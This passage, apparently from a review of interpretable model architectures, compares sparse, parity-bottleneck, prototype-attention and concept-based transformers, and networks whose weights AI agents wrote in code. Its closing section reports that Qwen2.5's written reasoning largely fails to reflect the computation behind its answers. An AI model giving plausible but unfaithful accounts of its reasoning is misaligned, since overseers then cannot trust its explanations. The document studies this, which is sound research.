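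*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. This matters because the same weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. But even with explanations for millions of weights, people would still have to work out how the weights combine.

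### Restricting the signals instead of the weights

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, found an approach that takes less compute. Their ParityTransformer keeps its weights dense but restricts the input to its feed-forward layers. Before each of these layers, the network must represent the current token with a few features from a very large set, and the layer receives only those features.

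Earlier designs of this kind needed a lot of memory because the network had to store a long list of numbers for every feature. The ParityTransformer calculates most of these lists when it needs them. Each calculated list is a pattern of plus and minus signs that depends on the feature's number written in binary. Feature 5, for example, is 101. The program might get one sign by counting the ones among the first two digits. There is one, an odd number, so the sign is minus. For another sign, it might count the ones among the first and third digits. There are two, an even number, so the sign is plus. The researchers chose which digits to count for each sign so that any two patterns agree in roughly half of their places, which keeps the features from interfering much with one another.

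They trained models of two sizes, and ordinary transformers to within about 1% of the same loss. The last column of the table multiplies the extra text by the extra time per token:

| ParityTransformer | Text it needed | Text the ordinary model needed | Time per token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 million parameters, three levels of features | 20 billion tokens | 2.1 billion | 2.06 times | about 19 times |
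| About 200 million parameters, two levels | 20 billion tokens | 2.1 billion | 1.47 times | about 14 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 20 billion tokens | 3.0 billion | 1.22 times | about 8 times |

Mack and colleagues themselves estimate that, at 1.3 billion parameters, their approach needs 8 to 14 times the resources of an ordinary model. The multiple was lower for the larger model, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The ordinary models were also trained on at most 3 billion tokens, far fewer than developers would normally use for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the multiple could be quite different after full training.

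The ParityTransformer takes less compute than a weight-sparse model, but people can interpret less of it. They can see which features enter a feed-forward layer, but the layer combines those features using dense weights. The attention layers don't limit which features enter, because applying that limit there made the features harder to interpret.

The ParityTransformer's features had mixed results. In a test where another language model tries to describe what each feature represents, they scored 0.80, while features that two standard methods extracted from an ordinary network after training scored 0.86 and 0.89. But researchers could change the ParityTransformer's answers by editing fewer features. For someone who only wants features that are easy to describe, it still seems better to train a network without restrictions and extract the features afterwards.

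### Replacing attention with prototypes

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice, keeping the feed-forward layers as they were and replacing attention with 32 channels per layer. Each channel has a prototype, a list of numbers that the network learns. A token's information goes mainly into the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens get information from the channels that match them. Each channel stores only an average of what it has received, usually with less weight on older tokens. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9 at each new token, for example, information from ten tokens earlier has about 35% of its original weight.

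Averaging unrelated things would blur them, so training should favour giving each channel its own subject. Here "interpretable" means that people can name what a prototype responds to, such as "woman", and change the model's behaviour by editing that prototype. Yordanov and colleagues report that such edits hardly affected perplexity.

The largest Prototype Transformer had 12 layers and was trained on about 339,000 web documents. It reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a transformer of the same depth and width based on Meta's LLaMA design. That is 14% higher, and means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 3.4% instead of 3.9%. Despite its higher perplexity, another language model tended to rate its passages higher when comparing text from the two models. Its lead was 46 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of the comparisons.

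The restriction seems to matter more with longer texts. In smaller versions of the models, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the LLaMA-style model's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9, but raised the Prototype Transformer's from 80.7 to 83.0. The channels probably can't hold enough information, since making them wider helped the most.

### Named concepts and the remainder

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic claim. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They call a model interpretable if it uses concepts in the same sense as its user, its predictions depend on the input only through those concepts, and it combines the concepts in a way the user can follow.

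They tested this on very small language models, with 4 to 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens, trained on simple children's stories. One model first estimated how far each of 623 named concepts applied to the text, then predicted the next token from a weighted sum of those estimates. It met all three conditions at least approximately, but its perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model.

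The researchers then added a second part, which they call the residual. In its simplest form, the score for each possible next token is

score = concept part + residual,

where the residual can use anything in the network. They trained the concept part as if the residual did not exist, and trained the residual to correct its mistakes. This closed most of the gap with the ordinary model, and their version had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based designs they compared. It also had 6.0 million parameters, against 4.2 million for the ordinary model.

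Suppose the concept part gives "dog" a score of 2 and "cat" a score of 1, and the residual adds 0 to "dog" and 3 to "cat". The model predicts "cat", and the concepts don't explain why. If someone strengthens a concept so that the concept part's score for "dog" rises by 0.5, the full model's score for "dog" should also rise by 0.5. People can therefore predict what a change to a concept will do, which helps them control the model. Barbiero and colleagues found that changing concepts affected their model about as much with the residual as without it.

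But the trade-off remains. When the researchers switched the residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of the model that used concepts alone. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the part that nobody can read. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes side channels like this as trading some of the match between a model's explanation and its computation for greater capability.

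Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, uses named concepts on a much larger scale. It learned about 33,000 concepts from labels and another 101,000 without them. Barbiero and colleagues set the unlabelled concepts aside and found that the model's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled ones. That is still too many for a person to follow, and limiting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

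The names can be unreliable too. Researchers often use models that handle both images and text to label concepts automatically. When Barbiero and colleagues asked three such models to judge how red some images were, all three made many mistakes, and two could give a different answer when two images swapped places.

Understanding a layer of named concepts is therefore far from understanding the whole model. The layer's advantage over the concepts that probes found in AlphaZero is that designers can make sure predictions depend on it. But people still have to find out how the network computes whether a concept applies. In the SmartVault, a concept named "diamond present" would have the same weakness as the reporter, because it too would depend on human labels.

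### Writing the weights directly

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (November 2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues had AI agents write a transformer's weights directly in code instead of using gradient descent. The agent sees how well its network does on 200 examples and revises it 30 to 50 times, but may not run any kind of training. A second agent checks that the first followed the rules and that people could understand its changes.

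On 13 tasks with known methods, such as multiplication and sorting, every network that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote got all 2,000 new test examples right. Its network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces them with their difference and the smaller number. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, and finally 4 and 0, so the answer is 4. The network does this with three units, which it uses 1,000 times.

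More capable agents also found simpler solutions. Across the 13 tasks, the median size of the smallest fully accurate network was 166 parameters for Opus 5.5, 41,600 for the weaker Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for the weakest, Haiku 5.5. If this holds more generally, better AI systems will make readable models easier to find, as well as training larger opaque ones.

The agents did less well with language. They wrote networks for four tasks: sorting questions by type, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The networks scored well above a baseline of always giving the most common answer on every task except deciding whether two sentences mean the same, where they scored below it. The best network for film reviews contains 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence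 after a word like "not". Mehta and colleagues call such rules crude, and the rules have much in common with the old grammars.

To test whether the networks were readable, one agent described each in at most 200 words and another rebuilt it from the description. The rebuilt networks were perfect on the 13 tasks with known methods and lost about 1.4 percentage points on the language tasks. But 200 words can't list 1,515 word patterns, so the second agent must have filled in many of them from its own knowledge of English. Without any description, its networks' predictions matched the originals' less closely, with a correlation of 0.51 instead of 0.74.

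These networks are probably the most readable transformers so far, but none of the 17 tasks involved predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the results don't yet show what it would take to build a competitive language model this way.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This is a weaker form of readability, because the text need not reflect the calculation behind the answer. Barbiero and colleagues measured how far the predictions and written reasoning of the model Qwen2.5 depended on the same internal information. On a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all), it consistently scored above 0.8. They conclude that written reasoning can sound plausible without explaining how the model reached its prediction.
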